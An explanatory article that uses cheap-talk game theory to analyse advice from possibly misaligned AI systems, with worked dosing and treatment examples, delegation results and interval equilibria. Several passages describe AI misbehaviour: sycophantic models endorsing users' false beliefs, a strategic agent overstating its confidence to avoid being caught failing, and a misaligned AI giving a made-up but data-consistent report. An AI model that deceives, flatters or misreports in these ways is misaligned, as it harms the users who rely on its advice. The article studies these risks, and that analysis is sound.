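# Cheap talk and strategic communication models of advice from a possibly misaligned AI

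## Advice as a game between an informed adviser and an uninformed listener

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable by the listener. Economists study it with sender-receiver games, in which one party knows a fact and sends a message about it to another party, who doesn't know the fact and makes a decision that affects both. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and later work applied it to areas including bargaining, politics and hiring.

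AI systems now give a lot of advice of this kind. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful AI Advisors* that a language model that summarises a résumé, explains a legal clause or ranks search results often works from material its user has not seen. Its objective may also differ from the user's. Recommender systems, for example, pursue engagement, and sales assistants pursue purchases. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) wrote in *Friend or Foe* that economic theory had "only recently started" to study AI misalignment, in which an AI system's objectives differ from those of the people it serves.

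### The order of play

The game has two players, an adviser (called the sender in most of the economic literature) and a listener (the receiver). First, chance determines the state, which is the fact on which the best decision depends. The adviser observes the state, but the listener has only prior beliefs, which are the probabilities the listener assigns to each possible state before hearing anything. The adviser knows these probabilities. The adviser then sends a message, and the listener revises the prior into posterior beliefs and chooses an action, which ends the game. Each player's payoff depends on the state and the action.

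The revision follows Bayes' rule:

P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) / P(message)

The term P(message | state) is the adviser's strategy, which gives the probability of each message in every state. The listener's strategy gives an action for every message. The two strategies form an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. Sobel (2007) states this as three requirements in *Signaling Games*. The adviser sends only messages that serve it best, given how the listener will respond. The listener takes the best action given the posterior. The posterior is derived from the strategy the adviser actually uses.

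That last requirement is stronger than it looks, because a listener in equilibrium knows how the adviser would speak in every state and interprets each message accordingly. The adviser can still send false messages, but the listener already allows for any habit of doing so, which real listeners may well fail to do.

An equilibrium is informative if the adviser's messages change the listener's beliefs about the state. In a babbling equilibrium, the messages are unrelated to the state and the listener ignores them.

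### What makes talk cheap

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, as does the survey *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996). A message is costless if the adviser's payoff does not depend directly on which message it sends, so a false recommendation is as easy to make as a true one. It is nonbinding if both parties remain free to do as they like afterwards, and nonverifiable if neither the listener nor a court acting for the listener can establish that it is true.

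Talk can still affect outcomes. A message doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, but people act on messages, and their actions change payoffs. Farrell and Rabin think that economists who dismiss cheap talk outright have confused these direct and indirect effects. A misinformed listener makes a poor decision, which also hurts the adviser if their interests overlap enough, so even a ruthless adviser can have a reason to tell the truth.

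Other kinds of communication drop one of the conditions. Hard evidence is verifiable. In Sobel's example, a pianist with a piano can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she plays no better. A costly signal is harder for some senders to produce than for others. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers can infer something about ability from a degree because less able workers find it harder to earn one. Commitment means that the adviser fixes its rule for sending messages before it learns the state and must keep to it, as in Bayesian persuasion.

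Hasani Balyani and colleagues classify AI advice as cheap talk rather than Bayesian persuasion, arguing that a language model writes its answer after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders could verify. This is reasonable for a single answer in a single conversation, but less clearly right for the company that built the model.

### Two treatments

Suppose a patient must choose between treatments A and B. Exactly one is right, and before any advice each is equally likely to be the right one. The patient gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the right treatment and 0 otherwise. Only the adviser knows which treatment is right.

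Without advice, the patient can only guess, and either choice gives an expected payoff of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If the adviser always names the right treatment and the patient trusts it, the payoff is 1. Advice is therefore worth at most ½ to the patient.

Bayes' rule gives the patient's beliefs in intermediate cases. Suppose the adviser names the right treatment 80 percent of the time, whichever treatment that is. When the patient hears "A", their probability that A is right rises from 0.5 to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. The patient follows the advice and expects a payoff of 0.8.

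The example does not yet specify the adviser's payoff, and most of the disagreement about AI advice is over what payoff to assume. An aligned adviser gets 1 when the patient chooses correctly, an opposed adviser gets 1 when the patient chooses wrongly, and an adviser with a sponsor might get 1 whenever the patient takes A, right or wrong. Any of them can say "Take A", so the patient has to decide how much weight to give that advice.

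Even a fully aligned adviser may fail to inform the patient. If the two share the same payoff, in one equilibrium the adviser tells the truth and the patient believes it, which gives each a payoff of 1. In another, the babbling equilibrium, the adviser always says "A" and the patient ignores it, which gives each an expected payoff of ½. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the adviser cannot influence a patient who ignores messages, and the patient learns nothing from a message that is always the same. In a third equilibrium, "A" means B and both players know it. Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd when, as here, the speaker has nothing to gain by lying. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then assess credibility by asking "Why would she want me to think that?" An AI adviser that writes in ordinary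 English also benefits from this shared starting point.

Many decisions, such as what dose of a drug to give, are a matter of degree. The usual model represents the state as a number ω between 0 and 1 and the action as a number a. The listener's payoff is −(a − ω)², which is highest when the action matches the state. The adviser's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², which is highest when the action exceeds the state by b, the adviser's bias. If b is 0, the two want the same action. Crawford and Sobel showed that if b is positive but small, the adviser can still credibly report roughly where the state lies.

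The listener may also be unsure what sort of adviser is speaking. An adviser's type is its private characteristics: its alignment, honesty and ability. (Much of the economics literature uses "type" for everything the sender knows, including the state.) In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI wants either to help or to hurt the person deciding on a treatment, and that person cannot tell which. The alignment probability, α, is the probability the listener assigns to the adviser being aligned.

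### Three ways a message can escape checking

The reason the listener cannot check a message makes no difference in a game that ends with the listener's action, but it matters a great deal in practice, because the truth may come out soon after the decision, decades later, or never.

Some advice can be checked only after the listener acts on it. The patient takes treatment A and within a week has recovered or has not. If the right treatment always works, the outcome settles whether the advice was true, but if it works only most of the time, the outcome is just evidence. The listener's decision can also determine whether she sees an outcome at all. In the model in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and the user either hands the task over or does it herself. She finds out whether the agent would have succeeded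 only if she hands it over, so an agent that expects to fail can avoid being seen to fail by persuading her to do the task herself.

Partial checks beforehand give only limited protection against a misaligned AI. Fudenberg and Liang consider a treatment that works for 40 percent of a population. The payoff is 1 for treating someone who needs it, −1 for treating someone who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. A previously unstudied attribute splits the population into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and the smaller group consists of exactly the people who need treatment. A misaligned AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. Since two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, the report is consistent with everything already known. A listener who acts on it treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need treatment, for an average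 payoff of −0.6. Ignoring the AI would have given 0, and an honest report 0.4.

Other advice can be checked only much later. Suppose A and B are both meant to prevent a disease that appears after thirty years. The patient will eventually learn something about whether the advice was good, but by then the developer will have retired the system that gave it, and the patient will have made many other decisions based on advice from the same system or its successors.

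Some advice cannot be tested by any later event. Suppose that treatment A would prolong the life of a patient who will never regain awareness, that treatment B would not, and that the family asks which is better for the patient. The answer depends on whether life without awareness is good for the person living it, which philosophers dispute and no follow-up examination can settle. Such advice is what economists call a credence good, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. In the game, the listener still gets a payoff of 1 or 0 but never learns which. The game also assumes that one answer is right and that the adviser knows it. Someone who thinks a disputed philosophical question has no right answer will not accept the game as a description of advice about it.

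### Who the adviser is when the adviser is an AI

The adviser can be the AI system itself. In Yachbes and Tardos (2026), *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, the AI agent observes the state of the world, while the human has only a prior and the agent's signal. The system's aims may differ from those its makers intended. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, suggest treating a trained system's goals as a random draw, which might match the user's interests on average but, because alignment is hard, still differ widely from them in any one system.

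Collina and colleagues mostly treat the developer as the strategic party, though. A company fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before deploying it, so the rule for answering is set before any user asks a question. They imagine a doctor who consults several medical models. Each favours better treatments, other things being equal, but also leans towards the drugs of the company that built or sponsored it. If the maker of treatment A trains such a model, the conflict of interest is between the patient and the maker. On this reading, the developer has something like the power to commit to a rule for answering, but a user who cannot tell from the weights how the model will answer may not benefit much.

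Training can also slant advice without any party intending it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

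Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a model can come to endorse users' false beliefs more often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's preferences between answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the answer's predicted reward and β is the strength of the training. If answers that endorse a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it, a small amount of this training is enough to make endorsement more common. In the example of the two treatments, the model would recommend A too often to a patient who writes that she is fairly sure it should be A, even though nobody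 involved stood to gain from A.

In this last case, saying that the adviser "wants" the patient's approval is shorthand for what training has selected. Sobel's glossary defines a behavioural type as a player who follows a fixed strategy whatever the others do, and a model with a trained habit of agreeing is close to one. The theory's account of the listener applies without change, since Bayes' rule requires only that the listener know how messages vary with the state. Its account of the adviser fits less well, because a trained habit does not change until somebody trains the model again. By contrast, a system that reasons about its listener can adjust to a sceptical one within a conversation, and a developer can adjust between releases.

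### Misleading advisers and mistaken ones

Bad advice can come from a lack of ability as well as from bad intent. Shapira and colleagues count an answer as sycophantic only if it endorses a false belief that the user has signalled. They exclude errors of competence, which a model would make without any such signal. Arghal and colleagues separate intent from ability in the adviser's type, which is either honest or strategic and, independently, either more or less able. The adviser knows its chance of success on each task. An honest adviser reports that chance truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over time.

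Even a task that is likely to succeed sometimes fails, so when an agent reports confidence and then fails, users can't tell whether it was bluffing or unlucky. Arghal and colleagues prove that, in a two-round game, this ambiguity rules out an equilibrium in which strategic agents report truthfully. If users believed that every agent was truthful, they would attribute each failure to an honest mistake, so an agent facing a hard task could claim confidence without risking its reputation for honesty.

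In the treatment example, a single message does not reveal whether an adviser makes honest mistakes or deliberately misleads. One adviser is honest but reads the evidence correctly only 80 percent of the time. Another always knows the right treatment but names the wrong one, at random, one time in five. In both cases the posterior probability that the recommended treatment is right is 0.8, so the patient should act the same way. Better data would improve the honest adviser's advice but not the other's, which will change only if its incentives or training change.

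The pattern of errors over many cases may reveal more. Suppose an adviser with a stake in A always says "A" when A is right, and also says "A" in 40 percent of the cases where B is right. This adviser is also correct 80 percent of the time. But a patient who knows its habits can fully trust "B", since the adviser never says it falsely. After hearing "A", the patient should put the probability that A is right at only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 percent. Lopsided errors like these are a reason to suspect a motive, but they do not prove one, because a faulty diagnostic test can also err mostly in one direction.

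## The view that uncheckable advice from an opposed adviser says nothing

Sceptics hold that an adviser's messages are useless to a patient in equilibrium when its interests conflict with hers and she cannot check what it tells her. A patient who suspects a motive behind the advice can discount it if she knows how the adviser's messages vary with the truth. Sceptics argue that no amount of discounting is enough in this case, because the adviser would exploit any meaning she gave to a message. Their argument rests on two short proofs, one for an adviser that wants the listener to fail and one for an adviser that wants the same action whatever the truth.

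### Strictly opposed interests

Interests are strictly opposed when every gain to the listener is an equal loss to the adviser. In the example of the two treatments, the payoffs of the opposed adviser and the patient always add up to 1. The proof uses the payoff each player can guarantee alone.

1. The patient can ignore the adviser and choose on her prior beliefs. That gives her ½, so no equilibrium gives her less.
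2. The adviser can ignore the state and send the same message every time. The patient cannot get more than ½ by responding to a constant message, so no equilibrium gives her more.
3. Her payoff in every equilibrium is therefore exactly ½, the same as without advice.

The same steps work for any number of states, actions and messages, with ½ replaced by whatever the best uninformed choice would give.

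Suppose the patient takes A with probability x after hearing "A" and with probability y after hearing "B". If x is larger than y, the adviser says "B" when A is right and "A" when B is right. The patient then chooses correctly with probability ½ × y + ½ × (1 − x), which equals ½ − (x − y)/2. A patient who always follows the advice is never right, and one who follows it 70 percent of the time is right 30 percent of the time. Doing the opposite of the advice is no better, because the adviser would switch to telling the truth. She is right half the time only if x equals y, which means her choice doesn't depend on the message.

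Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, argues that if the listener could do better by responding to a message, the response would by definition make the adviser worse off. He calls this the "grain of truth" in the intuition that talk is cheap, and concludes that only babbling equilibria remain. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, makes the more cautious claim that every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as babbling.

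The cautious version is right because a message can shift the listener's beliefs without raising her payoff. Suppose the patient starts out 90 percent sure that A is right. The opposed adviser says "A" 80 percent of the time when A is right and 40 percent of the time when B is right. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in A rises to about 95 percent after "A" and falls to 75 percent after "B". She takes A either way, so the adviser gains nothing by changing its messages. The messages are informative because they change her beliefs, but she is still right 90 percent of the time, as she would have been without them.

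The proof also requires opposed payoffs, and opposed rankings of the actions are not always enough. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, construct a game with three states and three actions in which the adviser always ranks the actions in the reverse of the listener's order. Each player's expected payoff is 2 without communication, but 2.25 in one equilibrium with communication. (The draft prints 11/4, but the payoffs it lists give 9/4.) The gain comes from a compromise action that in one state gives both players 3 out of a possible 4. They also prove that when there are only two states, as in the treatment example, opposed rankings are enough to prevent the listener from gaining anything from communication.

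### An adviser that always wants the same action

Few advisers want their listeners to fail, but one with a sponsor may want the patient to take A whether or not it is right for her. If one message made her more likely to take A than another did, the adviser would send that message in every state. She would then learn nothing about the state from it, leaving her with her prior and a payoff of ½.

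This rules out the adviser that had a stake in A but still said "B" in 60 percent of the cases where B was right. A patient who hears "B" and believes it will take B, so that adviser would do better never to say "B". If it always says "A", hearing "A" leaves her 50 percent confident in A instead of 71 percent.

Farrell and Rabin give an example from hiring. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and her employer thinks the two equally likely. The employer gets 1 for putting a high-ability worker in a demanding job, 3 for putting a low-ability worker in an undemanding job, and 0 for either mismatch. If it knew her ability, it would get 2 on average. But Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, so she would claim high ability either way. The employer therefore ignores her claim and offers the undemanding job, which gives it 1.5 on average. If Sally's ability is high, she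 also loses, getting 0 instead of 2, because the employer can't tell her true claim from the false one she would have made if her ability were low.

Kamada and Siththaranjan's main theorem covers both kinds of conflict when the listener has two actions, A and B. It assumes that neither player is ever indifferent between the actions and that the listener prefers each of them in some state. Messages can then affect her choice in equilibrium only if both players prefer A in some state and both prefer B in another. To see why, suppose that they never both prefer B. The adviser would send a message that makes B likelier only in states where it prefers B, and in all of those the listener prefers A. She would therefore choose A for certain on hearing the message, so it could not make B likelier.

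*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) applies the same logic to a model in which one party decides whether to cooperate with a sender whose private situation may be good or bad. The sender wants more cooperation in either situation, so its messages carry no information in any stationary equilibrium (one in which the pattern of behaviour stays the same over time). This result depends on talk being exactly free, because messages can convey some information if their cost differs even slightly between the two kinds of sender.

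With three or more actions, an adviser with a constant motive can sometimes be indifferent between messages, so informative equilibria are possible. Sceptics can reply that many of these equilibria are fragile. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that in one class of such games no informative equilibrium survives slight uncertainty about what the adviser prefers. Wolitzky explains that an indifferent adviser must vary its message with a state it doesn't care about, and even a slight private preference between the listener's actions would determine the message instead. But this is not a general proof of fragility. The same paper finds that when the adviser's preferences depend slightly on the state, some equilibria are robust and others are not.

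### The gazelle and the cheetah

Zack M. Davis made the argument informally in a LessWrong post, *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs* (2021). He starts from the premise that communication needs a convention linking signals to states. Two parties with the same interests can find one by trial and error. But if the sender benefits when the receiver's beliefs become less accurate, the incentive to deceive undermines the convention.

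Davis imagines a gazelle that can send messages to a cheetah by telegraph. Any gazelle, fast or slow, would like to report that it is too fast to be worth chasing, so the cheetah has no reason to read the messages. This is the constant-motive argument with two actions, chasing and not chasing. A fast gazelle can still communicate its speed by leaping with stiffened legs, higher than a weak or injured one could. The "differential signal costs" in the title are differences like this one between strong and weak gazelles.

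Citing work by Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, Davis adds that honest signals need not be wasteful. Signals can stay honest if breaking the convention leaves the signaler worse off, as it does where people punish liars. But people have to catch liars before they can punish them, and Davis grants that sanctions work better on matters that can be verified. This limit matters most for AI advice that nobody can check.

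Davis also wrote that no language could exist in which most sentences were lies. One commenter gave a counterexample in which people name a rock's true colour 40 percent of the time and otherwise name a wrong colour at random. If there are ten equally common colours, hearing "red" raises the probability of red from 10 to 40 percent, so the statements are useful even though most are false. This refutes the claim about how common lies can be, but it doesn't refute the argument from incentives. A speaker who gained from every wrong guess would name the true colour only 10 percent of the time, so "red" would carry no information.

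Another commenter doubted that communication is so fragile, because liars have existed for thousands of years and lying works less well the more people do it. Someone replied by citing Lysenkoism and the Challenger disaster as cases in which falsehood became normal and catastrophe followed. Both may be right, but catastrophes can't correct false advice on questions where no outcome ever shows who was wrong.

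A third commenter suggested that interests need only be compatible, not shared. The title is too strong if "common interests" means identical ones. The experiment *Communication without common interest* (2020) tested a case in which signal costs were too small to align the two sides, and found that they could still communicate in part. Davis's follow-up, *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021), makes the weaker claim that a shared code requires "some shared interests", and adds that no information could pass in a zero-sum game. That last claim goes slightly too far. As the example of the patient who was already 90 percent sure of A shows, information can pass between opponents, but not information that makes the listener better off.

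### The argument applied to AI

None of these works sets out a full argument against relying on an AI's answers to uncheckable questions, but their reasoning suggests one:

1. An AI's answer is cheap talk.
2. On some questions nobody will ever find out whether the answer was right, so no later event can reward or penalise the AI for it.
3. The AI wants the listener to choose wrongly, or it wants the same one of two actions whatever the truth.
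4. The listener knows what the AI wants and interprets its answers accordingly, and the AI responds to how she interprets them.
5. If an answer is cheap talk, the interests conflict in this way and both sides play an equilibrium, the listener does no better than she would without advice.
6. On such questions, therefore, she gains nothing by relying on the AI.

The theorems prove only step 5. The first four premises are claims about AI systems and the people who use them.

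Hasani Balyani and colleagues' argument about commitment supports the first premise. The proofs concern a single exchange and don't use the premise that nobody ever learns the truth. That premise rules out a case the proofs don't cover, in which an adviser that expects to be exposed may tell the truth to protect its reputation.

The conflict of interest in premise 3 is the most doubtful part. Fudenberg and Liang assume that their misaligned type of AI is strictly opposed to the user in order to calculate a worst case. In their model, someone who gives the worst case enough weight should withhold all new information from the AI and act on what is already known. This is the sceptic's conclusion, but they reach it as a precaution, and it is not evidence that any actual system is opposed to its users. A medical model that leans towards its maker's drugs but still favours better treatments is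 not strictly opposed to its users, and its advice still depends on the truth. A model trained into flattery may give uninformative answers, but because they follow the user's opinion rather than the state. Premise 3 also doesn't describe the situation of a listener who thinks the AI may well be aligned.

Premise 4 requires the listener to interpret the answers correctly. If she doesn't, the theorem no longer applies, but the case for caution may get stronger. In equilibrium an opposed adviser is useless but harmless, because the listener can always fall back on her prior. Harm comes from taking its answers at face value, as the decision maker in Fudenberg and Liang's model does whenever a report fits the known data. That decision maker can end up worse off than someone who ignored the AI. A failure on the AI's side can help the listener. If a trained habit made a model name the wrong treatment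 every time, and it did not adapt, a patient who knew of the habit could take the other treatment and always be right.

### Conflict and unverifiability

*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes that babbling is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game. This includes the game with a fully aligned adviser, so we can't predict anything about AI advice from the existence of a babbling equilibrium. The sceptic has to show that no other equilibrium is better for the listener, and that argument depends on the conflict of interest.

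The treatment example shows what each condition contributes. In the first case, nobody can prove which treatment is right. In the second, the adviser can prove it but is free to withhold the proof. The table gives the patient's payoff in the equilibrium that is best for her, starting from equal odds.

| What the adviser wants her to take | No proof exists | Adviser may offer proof |
|---|---|---|
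| The right treatment | 1 | 1 |
| Treatment A, right or wrong | ½ | 1 |
| The wrong treatment | ½ | ½ |

An aligned adviser can be fully informative even when the patient cannot check anything it says, so advice is not worthless just because it cannot be verified. This is also true of advice to the family that asks whether keeping the patient alive without awareness is good for the patient, provided the question has an answer and the adviser knows it.

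Advice from the adviser that always wants A is uninformative because the adviser can't prove it. If it could prove that A was right whenever A was right, the patient could infer from a missing proof that B was right, and she would always choose correctly. A strictly opposed adviser would never offer its proof, so evidence would help her only if she could demand it.

The patient cannot find out which row of the table applies to her by asking the adviser whether it is aligned. The answer would also be cheap talk, and an adviser of any of the three kinds would say yes if that made her easier to influence.

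## The view that partly shared interests let some information through

The sceptics' proofs do not cover milder conflicts of interest, such as when a medical model is biased towards its maker's drugs but still favours better treatments. Crawford and Sobel proved that an adviser can credibly reveal part of what it knows if the action it wants rises and falls with the truth and stays close enough to what the listener would want. In the standard example, we can calculate exactly how much the adviser can reveal.

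### Why a biased adviser speaks in intervals

In the earlier dosing example, the patient wants to take ω, the adviser wants her to take ω + b, and each loses the square of the difference between the dose she takes and the dose they want. Suppose she knows b and, before she hears any advice, every dose from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be best for her.

Exact reports cannot be credible. If the patient believed whatever number she heard, the adviser would add b to the truth. If she subtracted b to compensate, the adviser would add 2b, and so on without end.

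Vague reports can be credible, because they leave the adviser no way to exaggerate slightly. Suppose it says only which of several intervals contains the best dose. The patient then takes the midpoint of that interval. Consider two neighbouring intervals, with lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, that meet at t. Their midpoints are t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2. An adviser that observes a state of exactly t wants the dose t + b, and it must be indifferent between the two midpoints. If it preferred the upper one, it would also prefer it in states just below t, and would misreport them. Indifference means that t + b lies halfway between the midpoints:

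t + b = ½ [(t − ℓ₁/2) + (t + ℓ₂/2)] = t + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4

This gives ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Reports are less precise when the best dose is higher, because the adviser wants to exaggerate upward.

The N intervals must fill the whole scale, so their lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since ℓ₁ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number is

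N(b) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two intervals require b to be below ¼. Once b reaches ¼, only babbling remains, even though both parties still want a higher dose when the best dose is higher.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues list the finest possible intervals for four values of b. Without advice, the patient's expected loss would be 0.0833 for each value.

| Bias b | Number of intervals | Boundaries between intervals | Patient's expected loss |
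|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |

Coarser equilibria also exist. With b = 0.04, for example, the adviser and patient could settle on four intervals, three, two or one, and the one-interval equilibrium is babbling. Economists usually assume the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both parties prefer it before the adviser learns the state. This holds in the dose example because the patient's dose is right on average in every equilibrium, so the adviser's expected loss is always the patient's plus b². The adviser's bias never gets it a higher dose on average, and vaguer messages raise both parties' expected losses by the same amount.

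Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample and a corrected proof, and the theorem still holds.

### A bias of 0.12 worked through

With b = 0.12 and two intervals, the lower interval has length (1 − 4 × 0.12)/2 = 0.26 and the upper one 0.74. A patient who hears "low" takes 0.13, and one who hears "high" takes 0.63. If the best dose is 0.26, the adviser wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63. The adviser prefers 0.13 when the best dose is lower than 0.26 and 0.63 when it is higher, so it never gains by lying. For example, if the best dose is 0.2, it wants 0.32 and says "low", and if the best dose is 0.3, it wants 0.42 and says "high".

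An even split at 0.5 would fail because the patient would take 0.25 or 0.75, and the adviser would then say "high" whenever the best dose was above 0.38.

The expected squared error within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and the best dose falls in that interval with probability ℓ. With advice limited to two vague words, the patient's expected loss is therefore (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035, which is less than half of the 0.083 she would lose without advice.

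A shared language makes even this equilibrium less secure. An equilibrium fails Farrell's test, called neologism-proofness, if an adviser could benefit from making a new statement that the listener takes at its ordinary meaning. Suppose the adviser tells the patient that the best dose is above 0.593. If she believes it, she takes about 0.797. An adviser prefers that to 0.63 exactly when the best dose really is above 0.593, so she has good reason to believe the statement, and the two-interval equilibrium breaks down. Aybas and Callander (2024) note in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* that this test eliminates every equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel model. The exact boundaries are therefore doubtful predictions of what an adviser fluent in English would say, and language models tested on this game reveal more information than its equilibria allow. The more dependable lesson is that the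 patient loses some information, but not all of it, when the adviser has a known bias of moderate size.

### Letting the adviser decide

The patient could do better by letting the adviser set the dose. It would choose ω + 0.12 every time (assuming that doses slightly above 1 are possible), and her loss would be b² = 0.0144, less than half of what she loses when she listens and decides for herself. The adviser uses everything it knows, so her loss comes only from its bias.

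Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), proved a general version of this for a principal and a better-informed agent. The principal does better by delegating than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The dose example shows where the limit comes from. With N intervals, the patient's expected loss from advice is

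1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

If N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², so delegation is better whenever the adviser can say anything informative. If N is 1, the patient loses 1/12 by ignoring the adviser, so delegation is better if b is below about 0.289. For biases between 0.25 and 0.289, she learns nothing from the adviser's advice but still does better by letting it decide.

The limit falls if she knows more to begin with. Suppose she already knows that the best dose lies within a range 0.3 wide. She then loses only 0.3²/12 = 0.0075 by deciding alone, so an adviser with a bias of 0.12 should no longer decide for her.

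Delegation works only if the patient gives up control. If she can still change the dose, she will subtract 0.12 from whatever the adviser chooses, the adviser will anticipate this, and they will be back to vague reports. Dessein also found that a principal who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against having a person approve or reject each of an AI's proposals, but only where that person already knows roughly what the AI wants.

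If the patient doesn't know the adviser's bias, delegating can be much worse than taking no advice. A patient who only listens can ignore what she hears, so in equilibrium her average loss is never more than 0.083, but she gives up this protection when she hands over the decision. Suppose the adviser is either fully aligned with her or strictly opposed, and doses must lie between 0 and 1. An opposed adviser would choose the dose farthest from the best one, for an average loss of 7/12. This is seven times what she would lose by guessing, so she should keep the decision if she thinks the chance of an opposed adviser is above one in seven. Developers and users rarely know an AI system's bias as precisely as the patient knows b, so the case for delegating to one is weaker than the figure of 0.0144 suggests.

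### Comparing several issues

An adviser that wants a higher estimate whatever the truth cannot report credibly when it has information about only one quantity. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) proved in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that such an adviser can still say something credible if it has information about two or more quantities.

In their example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are. Each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. The network gains viewers when the audience thinks either scandal is serious. Suppose first that it gains equally from both and reports only which one is worse. The audience then estimates that scandal's seriousness at 2/3 and the other's at 1/3. These estimates add up to 1 whichever scandal the network names, so it has no reason to lie.

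Now suppose the network gains four times as much from the first scandal, perhaps for partisan reasons. A plain comparison no longer works, because naming the first scandal would be worth 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3 to the network and naming the second only 2, so it would always name the first. To be credible, the network needs a lopsided standard. Call the levels of seriousness θ₁ and θ₂, and suppose the network plays up the second scandal whenever θ₂ − ½ is greater than 0.36 × (θ₁ − ½), and the first otherwise. The audience's estimates, which both start at 0.5, then change as follows.

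| What the network plays up | Estimate for first scandal | Estimate for second scandal | 4 × first + second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scandal | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Second scandal | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

The audience barely reacts when the network attacks its favourite target and reacts strongly when it attacks the other, so the network is indifferent between the two attacks. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that a suitable dividing line exists no matter how strongly the adviser favours one issue, provided the adviser's preferences don't depend on the truth and the listener knows them.

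By the same reasoning, a company's medical model could credibly rank the company's own drugs for a patient, but not tell her how good they are overall. Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that if an adviser's payoff is a weighted sum of the listener's estimates on N issues, the adviser can reveal almost everything along N − 1 dimensions. It cannot reveal the weighted sum itself, and the listener's expectation of that sum stays the same whatever the adviser says.

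Advice can still be informative when the listener is slightly wrong about the adviser's preferences. If unexpected types of adviser are unlikely enough, the expected type can still inform her while the unexpected types always recommend the same thing. But an audience that wrongly believed the network cared equally about both scandals would hear about the first one every day and take it seriously every time.

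Better information can also hurt people who decide as a group. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model of a jury, a defence lawyer tries to persuade some jurors on one point by admitting that the defendant behaved badly in another respect. Each juror can make a better-informed choice, but all of them can end up worse off because jurors with different preferences also react to what the lawyer says.

### More than two options

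Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) point out in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that, outside the set-up of the scandal example, this reasoning guarantees that the listener's estimates change but not that her actions do. They therefore studied directly what an adviser with a known, constant motive can achieve.

Their leading example is a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad. The lawmaker thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. She adopts a reform only if she is at least 75 percent confident that it is good, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does, regardless of which reform is good.

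Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, they would adopt reform 2 whenever the think tank named it, so the think tank would always name it. Now suppose the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is the good one, and also in a third of the cases where reform 1 is the good one. When the think tank recommends reform 2, the lawmaker is then 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75 percent, confident that it is good. This makes the lawmaker indifferent between adopting reform 2 and keeping the status quo, so they can do each half the time. The think tank's expected payoff is then 1 whichever reform it recommends, so it has no reason to depart from its rule. Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility by "degrading self-serving information".

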